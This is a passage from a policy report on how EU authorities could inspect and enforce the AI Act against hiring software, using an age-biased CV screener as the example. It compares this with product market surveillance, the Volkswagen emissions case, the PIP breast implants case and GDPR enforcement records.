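| Full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data | AI Act, Art. 74(12) | Providers of high-risk systems only |
| Access to source code | AI Act, Art. 74(13) | High-risk systems only, as a last resort |

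An authority can use the first five powers on any AI system within the Act's scope. The last two cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. So an inspector who visited an employer today about banned emotion-recognition software could use only the first five.

The Act does not define remote inspection, and Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou suggest only that the inspector may not need to be in the same country as the firm. Germany's bill lets authorities use programming interfaces, which allow one program to send requests to another, or other forms of remote access. They can also bring in outside helpers for technical tasks. Read this way, the bill would let an inspector in Bonn send test CVs to screening software in Munich. Inspectors who want to enter the building must come during normal business hours unless there is an urgent danger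 to public safety.

The right to full access applies only against providers. An employer that wrote its own CV screener is a provider and must give the inspector access to its documentation and training data, while one that bought the same kind of software is subject only to the general powers. The buyer could argue that a list of rejected applicants is not "information on compliance and technical aspects of the product", the wording in the Market Surveillance Regulation. It would probably lose, because Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to cooperate with authorities, but the dispute could take months.

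Lawmakers were clearer about the AI Office's powers. Since July 2026 the office has been able to order a firm to give access to its AI system and explain it. It can also question staff, seal premises, order the firm to keep data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the firm complies. Article 14(4), which sets the minimum powers of national authorities, does not mention questioning staff or ordering a firm to keep data, but national law can add these powers.

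### From a suspicion to an order

Articles 79 and 80 of the AI Act set out how an authority gets from a suspicion to an order. The July 2026 amendments changed neither article.

Under Article 79, an authority that has "sufficient reason" to think an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate the system against all the requirements that apply to it. If fundamental rights are at risk, the authority must also inform and cooperate with the bodies that protect them, such as an equality body. If the system does not meet the requirements, the authority orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The firm has the same right to be heard as the charger's manufacturer.

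If the firm does nothing, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country. It notifies the Commission and the other countries, and if none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries' authorities must act too. This resembles the final stage of a product check.

Article 80 covers providers that claim an exemption from Annex III. If the vendor had described its CV-ranking tool as a filing aid, an authority could re-examine that claim and order the vendor to meet the high-risk requirements. It could also fine the vendor if it had misclassified the tool to avoid those requirements. Providers register such claims in an EU database, which authorities may use for these checks, so an inspection can start from the vendor's own entry.

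Article 82 covers high-risk systems, including hiring software, that meet every requirement but still endanger people's rights. After consulting the relevant rights body, the authority can order the firm to remove the risk. An employer that only changed a setting the vendor had provided for may not have broken any technical rule, so this article could be the inspector's best basis for an order.

### What the vendor's file shows, and what only the employer has

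Suppose the vendor launched the CV screener in January 2028, so the high-risk rules cover it, and an inspector takes up the case in spring 2029. The employer still receives 2,000 applications a year, and its version of the software still marks down applicants over 50.

The inspector would probably start with the vendor, which must keep a technical file for 10 years. The file should describe the software's purpose, its training data, its accuracy for different groups of people and the tests for discriminatory effects. Small vendors may supply some of this information in a simplified form. In the example, the file contains a truthful report that the standard version treats all age groups alike.

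The pages on settings customers can change are the most useful. If the vendor lets employers favour applicants who resemble past hires, its risk assessment ought to consider what happens when most of those hires were young. If the assessment omits this, the inspector has a case against the vendor, and a single order could protect applicants at every customer.

Only the employer can tell the inspector which settings it chose and when it changed them, which past hires it used as examples, what scores the applicants received and whom it invited. The vendor may know none of this. As the system's deployer, the employer must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. But the AI Act does not specify in detail what a hiring system's logs must contain, so they might record when the software ran and which version it was, without the scores.

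The scores may be in the employer's recruitment database, if they still exist. Under data protection law, employers must delete rejected applicants' files once they no longer need them for purposes such as defending a legal claim. An inspector who arrives in spring 2029 may therefore find complete figures for only the previous six months.

Half a year would be enough in this example. It would cover about 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are over 50. The employer would have invited 10 of those 200, while a system that ignored age would have invited about 20. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large in about one half-year out of 250.

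A smaller employer would be much harder to assess. With 200 applications a year, even a full year's records would show only 40 older applicants, with two invitations instead of the expected four. Chance alone would produce two or fewer in about one year out of five.

### Three ways to test for an age effect

The simplest method is to compare outcomes. Over a year, the employer invites 20 of 400 applicants over 50 to interview, or 5%, and 180 of 1,600 younger applicants, or about 11%. Older applicants are less than half as likely to be invited. As a rule of thumb, US regulators look more closely at hiring when the rate for one race or sex is below four-fifths of another's. EU law has no fixed figure, so the inspector would have to argue that the gap is large enough to matter.

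This comparison requires the applicants' ages. If the employer never asked for them, the inspector can estimate them from graduation years. Data protection law gives special protection to sensitive categories such as ethnic origin and health, but age is not one of them. The strict conditions that the Digital Omnibus sets for using sensitive data in bias checks would therefore apply to a similar check for ethnic discrimination, but not to this one.

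Outcome figures can show a gap between age groups but not its cause. To isolate the effect of age, the inspector can take 100 CVs and make a second version of each, with the same qualifications and relevant experience but an earlier graduation date and a longer career. Both versions then go through the employer's software. If the software ignored age, the older version would get the lower score in about half of the pairs, leaving aside ties. If it got the lower score in 65 or more of the 100 pairs, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce such a result only about twice in a thousand tests.

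Paired CVs are more informative than a sample of 100 real files, because every pair tests the same point. The inspector can also invent them, so doesn't need any real applicant's data. They are difficult to write because a person of 55 usually has more experience than a person of 35, and some of it may be relevant to the job. If the older version also mentions outdated software, a lower score might be due to that rather than age.

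The inspector must run this test on the employer's version of the software, with the employer's settings, because the vendor's standard version would pass. Germany's bill would probably let the inspector send the CVs through a programming interface. In a country without such a rule, the wording on remote inspection is unclear, and the employer might argue that inspectors may look at the software but not use it. Article 77 of the Act weakens that argument. It lets a body that protects fundamental rights ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system if the documents are not enough to settle the matter.

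To find out who caused the effect, the inspector can put the applications from the last recruitment round through the software again, once with the vendor's standard settings and once with the employer's. If the software selects 39 older applicants for interview with the standard settings and 20 with the employer's, the employer's settings are very likely the cause. This test is the most convincing of the three, but it requires the old CVs and probably some help from the vendor.

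None of these tests requires source code. The vendor's code is probably the same for all customers, whereas the fault in the example comes from the employer's settings and past hires. The inspector would not get the code anyway, because the Act allows access only if the other tests have failed or proved insufficient, and here they would work.

### Trade secrets and other limits

A firm can't refuse an inspection by calling its software a trade secret. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, however, authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their task. They must protect business secrets, including source code, and delete the data when they no longer need it.

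The balance between access and secrecy was controversial during negotiations on the Act. According to Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, large technology companies such as Microsoft and Google worried about their intellectual property. Other critics called access to training data unworkable because a developer may no longer have the data. They added that keeping it could conflict with the data protection rule against storing more than necessary. Some scholars instead worried that confidentiality would make it harder for civil society to learn how AI systems work.

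For rejected applicants, confidentiality probably matters more after an inspection than during it. The Market Surveillance Regulation requires authorities to publish information relevant to protecting "end users". The end user of a charger is the person who plugs it in, whereas the end user of a CV screener is the employer, not the applicants being screened. An authority could still publish its findings, but the duty to inform the public was not written with applicants in mind.

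Equality bodies also depend more on the market surveillance authority than they used to. Before July 2026, the Act entitled them to request a firm's AI documentation directly. They now ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary and without undue delay. Firms have one contact instead of two, but equality bodies must wait for the authority to get the records.

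The market surveillance authority can order a change to the software, but it does not decide whether the employer has discriminated unlawfully. A rejected applicant who wants compensation has to go to court, where the employer may try to justify the difference in treatment. EU employment law allows some distinctions by age if they serve a legitimate aim and are proportionate.

A legal challenge can delay an order. Under Germany's bill, an objection to an order from BaFin, the financial supervisor, doesn't suspend it. The bill makes no such exception for the Bundesnetzagentur's orders on hiring software, so under general German administrative law an objection would normally suspend them unless the agency had required immediate compliance and given reasons. A bank might have to correct its credit-scoring system at once, while an employer could keep using a faulty CV screener during the dispute.

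### Manuals, pilots and joint checks

Inspectors of goods can rely on the network's guide and, for most products, on a technical standard. A laboratory testing the charger takes the test voltage from the standard. The standards for high-risk AI were late, according to the recitals published by the Council of the EU (2026). Until standards or guidance are agreed, each authority must decide for itself how large an age gap is acceptable and how many paired CVs are enough.

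Germany's bill does require inspection criteria for one subject, the cybersecurity of high-risk AI. The Bundesnetzagentur must write joint instructions for checking it with the authority responsible for the EU's cybersecurity rules on digital products. BaFin must write its own for the financial sector, in agreement with both authorities. Inspecting for bias in hiring would require similar instructions, which would be harder to write because the inspector has to judge the effect on people as well as the software.

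The Bundesnetzagentur noted on its English-language page *Market surveillance* that no market surveillance structures were in place for the Annex III fields. The page still gives the old starting date of August 2026, so the agency probably wrote it before the postponement and may have made progress since.

In March 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees AI in the EU's own institutions, published a plan for 2026 and 2027. It reports in *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026) that it has begun organisational and procedural preparations. Its experience could be particularly useful to national authorities, because much of the AI it supervises is software that institutions use for their own work.

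Article 74 lets authorities propose joint investigations into categories of high-risk systems that they have found to present a serious risk in at least two countries. These investigations, which the AI Office helps to coordinate, are therefore better suited to following up known problems than to finding unknown ones.

### Broad powers, but against whom?

Supporters of the current arrangement can argue that inspectors have more power over AI than over goods. An inspector checking a charger gets a sample and a technical file, while one checking a high-risk AI system can also demand the data the developer used and, if necessary, the source code. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou think lawmakers added these rights because it is so hard to understand how an AI system works.

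Product authorities also have experience of working at the user's premises. According to the network's guide, inspectors may not be able to check large industrial products fully until they have been assembled or installed, for example in a factory. In principle, an authority that can examine a press in a car plant should also be able to examine software in a personnel department.

An authority can use these powers only once it has identified a firm, because it must address its request for documents to somebody and decide which building to enter. Micklitz and Sartor (2024) argue in *Compliance and enforcement in the AIA through AI* that authorities will have to set up "appropriate discovery mechanisms" before they can investigate on their own initiative. They also suggest that authorities use AI to handle the large amount of information that the AI Act generates.

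The usual criteria for choosing a target don't help much with internal software. A market survey can identify the vendors of CV screeners and their market shares, but software an employer wrote for itself has no seller and no market share. Most employers would have no record under the Act, and applicants who don't know why they were rejected rarely have grounds to complain.

The objection is weaker in law. Authorities need "sufficient reason" to begin a full evaluation under Article 79, but they can request documents or make a visit without any suspicion, as long as they act proportionately and set priorities by risk. The network recommends planned checks where the effects of a breach are not immediately visible, such as chronic illness from toxic substances. Age bias in a CV screener is similar because it becomes visible only across many cases.

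An authority could therefore write to 100 large employers that use CV screeners, without suspecting any of them, and ask each for a table of applications and invitations by age group. If each reply needed 20 hours to obtain and analyse, the exercise would take 2,000 hours, or about 7% of the time the German government planned for the Bundesnetzagentur's market surveillance. The employer in the example would stand out immediately if it were among the 100 and answered truthfully.

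However, the authority would miss employers that had few applicants or had already deleted their records. It would also need a list of employers that use such software, and nobody is known to have one. If it chose at random from 10,000 such employers, the employer in the example would have a 1% chance of receiving the letter in any given year.

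## The record with physical products

Market surveillance authorities have checked goods for decades, with mixed results. They find many faulty products among those they check, but they check only a tiny share of what people buy. Outsiders, such as university researchers and surgeons, uncovered some of the worst failures.

### Alerts and checks

Authorities sent 4,671 alerts in 2025 through Safety Gate, the alert system for dangerous consumer products formerly called RAPEX, according to EUbusiness' *Cosmetics the most dangerous products on EU market*. That was 13% more than in 2024 and the most since the system began in 2003. Authorities also reported 5,794 follow-up actions, 35% more than the year before. In these, an authority typically looks for a product that another country has flagged and deals with it in its own country.

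The Commission sees the growth in follow-up actions as a sign that the system is becoming more effective. That seems fair, because follow-up actions show countries acting on each other's findings. The number of alerts is harder to interpret, since it rises both when more dangerous products arrive and when authorities report more diligently.

Imports have grown much faster than checks. About 4.6 billion small parcels entered the EU in 2024, according to Spielwarenmesse's *EU customs control action*, and the number had doubled every year since 2022. Customs officers check goods at the border, and market surveillance authorities take over once the goods are on the market. A speaker at a November 2025 meeting of the European Forum for Manufacturing described the authorities as overwhelmed and said that they inspected 82 of every million items. Pandiello (2026), in *EU customs controls fail to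 keep pace with e-commerce surge, report shows*, reports from a Commission study that the control rate has since fallen to its lowest level since 2022.

Checking one item in 12,000 can still catch faults in goods made in large numbers. If 50,000 people order the same charger, inspectors working at that average rate would check about four copies, and a single failed copy is enough to take the whole model off sale. There is only one copy of the employer's version of the CV screener, so inspectors who don't check that copy won't find the fault.

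### High failure rates and how inspectors chose the products

Recent checks of goods from online shops found very high failure rates. Agence Europe's *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages* describes the largest, a customs operation between April and June 2025. Tanti's *Online shopping shake-up* (2026) gives results for other coordinated checks that year, and Soares's *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny* (2026) reports tests by consumer groups in France, Denmark and Germany. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports another check, which covered only the information in online listings.

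| What was checked | Where the products came from | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 toys and small electronic items | Mainly Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon | More than 50% |
| Laboratory tests in the same operation | Items that officers sent to a laboratory | 84% dangerous |
| Cosmetics | Online sellers outside the EU | 65% |
| Personal protective equipment | Online sellers outside the EU | 60% |
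| 81 products that consumer groups bought | Temu and Shein | 73% |
| Nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products | 35 online marketplaces | 42% lacked required information |

None of these figures gives the failure rate for all goods on sale in the EU. The customs officers concentrated on four sellers, which account for more than 90% of small parcels, so that choice alone would hardly distort the result for parcels. But the officers checked only toys and small electronics, and they probably opened the parcels that looked suspicious. The laboratory figure reflects a further selection, since officers have little reason to pay for testing a toy that looks fine.

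How officers select products can greatly change the failure rate they report. Suppose 10,000 toys arrive and 1,000 are unsafe. Officers who picked 200 at random would find about 20 unsafe toys. If they picked 200 from a few sellers whose toys fail half the time, they would find about 100 and report a failure rate of 50%, although the rate for the whole shipment is 10%. Targeting suspect sellers is a sensible way to use scarce inspectors, but it only works if they already know which sellers to suspect.

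The EU's joint testing campaigns have the same limitation. In CASP, authorities from EU and EFTA countries jointly choose types of product, collect samples and have them tested. A parallel project, JACOP, covers compliance with a wider set of product rules. National authorities generally pick samples they have some reason to doubt, so the results describe risky parts of the market.

An authority that starts to supervise hiring software has no such history of bad sellers to guide it. Suppose 5% of employers that use CV screeners (an invented figure) had one with a serious age effect. If the Bundesnetzagentur chose employers at random and spent 500 hours on each, its planned 57 investigations a year would find about three of them. With some experience, the agency would find more by targeting its investigations, although past cases would point it towards the kinds of employer it had already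 caught.

Small countries can't afford a laboratory for every product, so they share laboratories through joint campaigns. To check hiring software, authorities could similarly share a tested set of paired CVs, though each would still have to run them on the employer's own version of the software.

### How much countries differ

The number of inspectors is hard to compare across countries. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2958* (2024) requires countries to report the staff and budget of their market surveillance authorities, but they may give aggregated or indicative figures for all their market surveillance. A country can comply without reporting how many people check toys and how many check machines.

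Figures on checks are somewhat better. The European Commission's Single Market Scoreboard compares countries by investigations per million inhabitants, using the shared database ICSMS. The Commission warns that some countries probably under-reported in the early years, which partly explains the strong growth between 2019 and 2024. A country with few recorded investigations may have carried out more than it reported.

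Still, the differences between countries seem real. Pandiello reports that the Commission found wide gaps between national authorities. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, also sees considerable differences in supervision and enforcement. It has an interest in stricter control because its members earn money by testing products, but here it agrees with the Commission.

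Ireland's office for construction products is a small-scale example of market surveillance. The figures in NMSO's *Market Surveillance Activities* (2025) add up to 111 inspections logged in ICSMS and 26 findings of non-compliance. Firms corrected the problem voluntarily in 20 cases. The office imposed restrictions in the other six and prosecuted nobody. It also sent 353 requests for information, about three for every logged inspection. Much of the work was therefore correspondence, which an authority could do just as well with a firm that uses AI.

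Germany has a rare numerical benchmark for routine coverage. Its product safety law gives the federal states a guideline of 0.5 product samples per 1,000 inhabitants a year, or about 42,000 samples nationwide. It is unclear whether all 16 states reach it. A state can get closer to the figure by checking many simple products than by testing a few complicated ones.

Authorities could not meet a benchmark of that size for software. At 200 hours each, 42,000 investigations would take 8.4 million hours, or 5,250 full-time posts. The German government planned 17.8 posts for the Bundesnetzagentur's market surveillance of AI. A more realistic target would count letters and short questionnaires as checks, much as the Irish office relies on requests for information. Without any target, nobody can say whether an authority's routine coverage is too low.

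### The planned European Product Act

The Commission wants to reform this system through a European Product Act. According to a note the Council of the EU circulated in 2026, the act would combine the general rules for products with a revised Market Surveillance Regulation. The Commission first planned to propose it in the third quarter of 2026. *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026) gave the date as 6 October, but Soares reported on 25 November that the Commission had delayed the proposal.

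A draft European Commission overhaul of import rules, seen by journalists, would require a firm established in the EU to take legal responsibility for each imported product. Online marketplaces could become liable for some illegal goods, and importers would pay a fee towards the cost of checks. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) also mentions centralised enforcement. The Commission may still change the draft.

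National authorities carry out the EU's coordinated product safety sweeps. The Commission coordinates the sweeps and may take part when invited, but it has no investigative powers of its own in them, as the law firm Covington explains in *A Product Market Surveillance Authority for the European Union* (2026). The most centralised of the paper's models for an EU authority resembles the European Securities and Markets Authority, which can itself investigate and inspect the firms it supervises. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) favours central powers for cases of common EU interest. The TÜV-Verband proposes an EU agency for product compliance.

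However, authorities may already have the powers they need. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology manufacturers, argued in February 2026 that authorities leave many of their existing tools unused because enforcement is too weak. Manufacturers who follow the rules have good reason to complain, since they compete with importers who don't.

The reform would help little with software used inside firms. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), it aims to update old rules and protect the single market from unsafe goods, particularly those ordered online from outside the EU. A parcel fee and a duty on marketplaces would not bring an employer's CV screener to anyone's attention. A central authority might help with the screener's vendor, which probably sells in several countries.

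The act could still affect AI indirectly. The AI Act borrows many of its inspection powers from the Market Surveillance Regulation, so rewriting that regulation may change what AI inspectors can do. The EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, wants the revision to address AI and wants the authorities to have adequate resources. In countries where the same organisation checks parcels and AI, pressure to deal with billions of parcels may leave few staff to check software.

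### Machines at work

Factory machines are the closest physical parallel to software used inside firms, because few outsiders see either in use. A shopper can complain about a faulty charger, but if the guard on a metal press doesn't close properly, people outside the factory are unlikely to know.

Labour inspectors fill much of this gap. They already visit workplaces, and in several countries, including Sweden, Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands, the labour inspectorate is also the market surveillance authority for machinery. In Germany, the states' workplace safety authorities often do both jobs. An inspector who finds a defective machine can pass the case to a colleague in the same organisation.

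Accident reports are the other main source of leads for inspectors. EU workplace safety law requires employers to list accidents that leave a worker unfit for more than three days, and to report accidents to the authorities under national rules. Each year in the EU, nearly three million workplace accidents keep someone off work for at least four days, and more than 3,000 people die. Many of these accidents involve no machine, and employers don't report all of them, but inspectors still get a steady supply of leads from the reports.

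When a worker loses a finger in a press, the inspector has to find out whether the employer removed the guard or the manufacturer delivered the press without an adequate one. If the employer removed it, an order under workplace safety law is enough. If the manufacturer is at fault, workers in every factory with the same press are at risk, and the case belongs with market surveillance. Telling the employer to fit a better guard would protect workers only in that factory.

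With the CV screener, as with a machine, either the vendor or the employer may have caused the problem, so the same routine carries over fairly well. The authority would inspect the system where it is used, work out which of them caused the problem, and tell the other authorities if it was the vendor.

Harm from AI software can be harder to notice than an accident with an industrial press. When a worker loses a finger, it happens inside the firm, in front of colleagues, and the employer has to deal with it. The older applicants whom the CV screener marks down are strangers to the firm and to each other. Harm from software that allocates shifts or rates employees' performance is easier to notice, because the people affected work in the same building and can compare their experiences. They may also have a works council to speak for them.

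Employers must also check machines for defects. When the safety of equipment depends on how it is installed, EU law requires employers to have a competent person inspect it before first use and to keep the results. The AI Act puts no comparable duty on most employers that use hiring software.

Germany has gone further. Since 2026, each state's labour inspectors have had to visit at least 5% of its workplaces every year. At that rate, an average workplace can expect a visit about once in 20 years. If the Bundesnetzagentur had to investigate 5% of 10,000 employers that use CV-screening software, at 200 hours each, it would need 100,000 hours, or about 62 full-time posts. Labour inspectors could do a small part of this work with little extra effort by asking, on visits they make anyway, which software the firm uses to hire and manage people. The German states would have to agree with the Bundesnetzagentur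 on how to pass on the answers.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

The Volkswagen case is a useful comparison because the defect was in software. The company programmed its diesel engines to recognise the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and length of the drive. The exhaust cleaning worked fully during the test but much less on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

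The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organisation, found the problem while trying to show that diesel cars could be clean. It expected the cars sold in the US to prove this, and in 2013 it paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three of them on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

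Even then, regulators needed more than a year to get the true explanation. After the results came out in 2014, California regulators and the US Environmental Protection Agency questioned Volkswagen, which blamed technical problems and recalled cars. California tested the repaired cars and found emissions were still far too high. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015.

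European authorities had been warned earlier. By 2011, the Commission's own research centre had measured much higher emissions from diesel cars on the road than in the laboratory. None of the national authorities that had approved the cars investigated the warning far enough to find the software. A European Parliament inquiry later blamed both the Commission and the national governments. The main problem in Europe was that no authority felt responsible for acting on the available information.

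The most obvious lesson for AI is to test a system as people actually use it. For the CV screener, that means sending paired CVs through the employer's version, which is equivalent to the drive on the road. The vendor's report is truthful, but it corresponds to the laboratory test.

The discovery would be harder to repeat, because researchers can't rent the employer's CV screener as they can a diesel car. They can partly get around this by sending invented applications. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 of them to 108 large US companies, varying details such as names that suggested the applicant's race. They found that discrimination was concentrated in a minority of the firms.

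That method needs many applications to produce a reliable finding about a single employer. In the CV-screening example, researchers who sent 100 matched pairs would expect about 11 invitations for the younger applicants and five for the older ones, a gap that chance could plausibly produce. The 200 extra applications would also increase the employer's yearly total by a tenth, and somebody might notice. The researchers would see only the invitations, so they could not tell whether the software or a recruiter had caused the gap, whereas an inspector with access to the scores could.

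Volkswagen's regulators could also put pressure on the company by withholding the approval it needed for the next year's cars. AI authorities will mostly lack that power, because most Annex III systems need no outside approval. An authority will have to prove its case first, or at least find enough evidence to justify a provisional restriction.

After the scandal, the EU required countries to carry out at least one check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, or 75 checks for a country with 3 million registrations. It also allowed the Commission to test cars itself. Lawmakers could set a similar minimum for high-risk AI, but the AI Act contains none.

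### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. Unlike most hiring software, the implants had to pass an outside check, and the notified body TÜV Rheinland supervised PIP's quality system.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so staff could hide the industrial silicone. The auditors did not examine the implants or the business records, which might have shown that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

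Surgeons found that unusually many PIP implants were rupturing and reported it to the French health products agency. In March 2010, the agency inspected the factory, found silicone not approved for implants, and stopped the sales. By then, the fraud had gone on for years, partly because doctors report only some of the problems they see with medical devices.

In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German patient's lawsuit against TÜV Rheinland. It found that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. EU medical device law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

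Surprise inspections are also useful for software, perhaps even more so, because an employer can change a setting in seconds, whereas PIP's staff had to move drums of silicone. An inspector therefore needs to see the record of past changes as well as the current settings. It also helps to compare documents from separate sources. PIP's purchase invoices might have contradicted its production records, and an employer's list of invitations may contradict a vendor's report that the software treats all ages alike.

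But PIP was deceiving its auditors, while the employer in the example is not deceiving anybody and would probably answer an inspector's questions truthfully. It has never compared the invitations by age, so it has no results to hide or disclose.

Hiring software also has no obvious equivalent of the surgeons. A surgeon who removes a ruptured implant can see the damage, identify the brand and remember earlier patients with the same problem. A rejected applicant has only a rejection email to go on. Staff at a job centre or recruitment agency might notice that one employer never interviews their older clients, but they would seldom know that software was involved, or which product it was.

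## The record of data protection authorities under the GDPR

Data protection authorities were inspecting firms' internal systems well before the AI Act. They enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles information about people. An employer that stores and scores CVs falls under it whatever software it uses. The authorities can demand documents, enter premises, order changes and fine a firm up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

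Data protection authorities are the nearest large-scale precedent for supervising AI inside firms. They have uncovered serious abuses of workers' data, but complaints take up much of their time, and in the best-known workplace cases journalists or employees usually noticed the problem first.

### Staff and technical skills

The national authorities coordinate their work in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). EDPB (2023) expected Germany's federal and state authorities to have about 1,095 full-time staff in 2024, Poland's 344, the Irish and Dutch authorities about 260 each, and Italy's 178. The German total is about 60 times the 17.8 posts planned for AI market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur, but the data protection staff deal with every use of personal data, from doctors' records to doorbell cameras.

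The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) found that all but two data protection authorities gained staff between 2020 and 2024, and that Ireland's staff grew by 79%. Budgets rose by more than half in 13 countries and fell only in Greece. Even so, only five authorities thought they had enough staff.

Between June 2022 and June 2023, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights conducted 70 interviews with staff of data protection authorities in all 27 EU countries. According to its report, *GDPR in practice* (2024), several authorities struggled to recruit lawyers and IT experts because companies pay more. Some countries hire through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. The authority then has to train them on the job, which slows its work and lowers the quality in the meantime.

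Current figures on the authorities' technical specialists are scarce. A 2020 count by the browser company Brave found that only five of 28 national authorities had more than ten. France's authority, the CNIL, set up an AI unit in January 2023 with five people. The authorities also train each other. In October 2025, 50 officials from 24 countries attended an EDPB course on auditing AI, where a Dutch colleague had them build algorithms and French staff described audits of AI models.

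The data protection authorities have only a modest head start in overseeing AI. After eight years and large budget increases, they still complain of the same shortage of specialists that the German government expects at the Bundesnetzagentur.

### Complaints and the time left for anything else

Data protection authorities together receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, and the GDPR requires them to handle each one. Most officials FRA interviewed said they lacked the time and staff to do so. Many complaints are petty or repetitive, but an authority that ignores one risks a lawsuit. Some interviewees said their authority lacked the resources to open any investigations on its own initiative. The European Commission, however, points out that authorities are free to decide how to divide their resources among their tasks.

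The authorities' workload is still growing. MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints* describes 2025 as a record year for many authorities. Complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor rose from 555 in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. The supervisor linked the increase to growing use of AI tools. If these tools make complaints easier to write, authorities will have even less time to look for problems that nobody complains about.

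The five countries with the most complaints handle them very differently. The figures below come from the European Commission and the EDPB, with the 2025 fines taken from the EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026). A measure can be a fine, a reprimand or an order to change something.

| Country | Staff, 2022 | Complaints, 2022 | Complaints per member of staff | Decisions imposing a measure, 2022 | Fines, 2025 |
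|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,046 | 32,300 | 31 | 3,261 | 499 |
| Italy | 148 | 30,880 | 209 | 222 | 190 |
| Spain | 218 | 15,128 | 69 | 774 | 324 |
| Netherlands | 174 | 13,133 | 76 | 17 | 4 |
| France | 270 | 12,193 | 45 | 178 | 84 |

Workload explains only part of the difference. The Spanish and Dutch authorities had about the same number of complaints per staff member, yet the Spanish authority imposed 45 times as many measures. Authorities may not all count complaints and decisions in the same way, but a gap that wide probably also reflects how each authority prefers to work.

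The authorities still opened more than 20,000 own-initiative investigations between May 2018 and late 2023, about 70% of them in Germany, Hungary, Austria and France. German authorities opened 7,647, which is about 1,400 a year, or 1.4 a year per member of staff. At that rate, staff in the Bundesnetzagentur's 17.8 posts would open about 25 a year, far fewer than the 57 to 142 that the planned hours could cover in theory. The estimate of 25 may be too low, since data protection officials spend much of their time on complaints and advice, while the Bundesnetzagentur has separate posts for those tasks.

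Data protection authorities can carry out own-initiative investigations with checklists, without searching a firm's servers. Bavaria's data protection authority for private firms publishes the checklists it uses so that other companies can check themselves against the same questions. An AI authority could likewise publish a set of paired CVs for testing hiring software, and employers it never visits might run the test too.

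### Fines, and what the 1.3% figure measures

Data protection authorities imposed 2,161 fines worth about €1.16 billion in 2025, according to the country table in the EDPB report. Ireland and France accounted for 88% of that amount. The 2,073 fines imposed in other countries averaged about €69,000, and the 542 of those imposed in Slovakia averaged less than €900. The report's text gives a total value €15 million lower than the table's.

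Nearly all of the French total came from two fines over cookies, €325 million for Google and €150 million for the retailer Shein. Cookies are small files that websites use to track visitors. An official with a web browser can collect much of the evidence in such a case, and the EDPB offers free software for the purpose. To see an employer's CV screener, the official would need the employer's help.

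GDPR fines have totaled €7.1 billion since 2018, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026). CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of €6.11 billion and notes that its database probably misses many cases.

Most cases, however, end without a fine. noyb, an Austrian non-profit that brings privacy complaints and lawsuits, calculated that 1.3% of cases from 2018 to 2023 led to one. Its *Data Protection Day* (2025) compares the number of fines with the number of complaints and own-initiative investigations in those years. The Commission's rounded totals, about 6,700 fines and roughly 570,000 cases, give a similar rate of 1.2%. National rates ran from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands.

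This rate does not measure how often authorities punish proven violations, because the 570,000 cases include complaints without merit, complaints still awaiting a decision and more than 20,000 that ended in a settlement. One fine can also resolve dozens of complaints about the same company. noyb contrasts the low rate with the 3.7 million speeding tickets Spain issued in 2022, but speed cameras report only drivers they have already measured breaking the limit.

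A fairer measure would count every decision that imposes something on a firm. By the table's figures, Germany made about ten such decisions per 100 complaints in 2022, Spain five, France between one and two, and Italy less than one. The Netherlands made about one per 770 complaints. These ratios are also rough, since a decision often concerns a complaint from an earlier year. Germany and Spain look better on this measure than on noyb's, but the Netherlands and Italy look little better.

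noyb sees the cause in a lack of political will, and notes that the Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% in four years without many more fines. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, another campaign group, makes a similar point in Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*. It puts the authorities' combined budget at more than €320 million in 2022, twice as much as in 2016. Both groups want tougher enforcement, just as the officials whom FRA interviewed want bigger budgets. The comparison between Spain and the Netherlands favours the campaigners on this point, though even a determined authority needs someone who can read a database.

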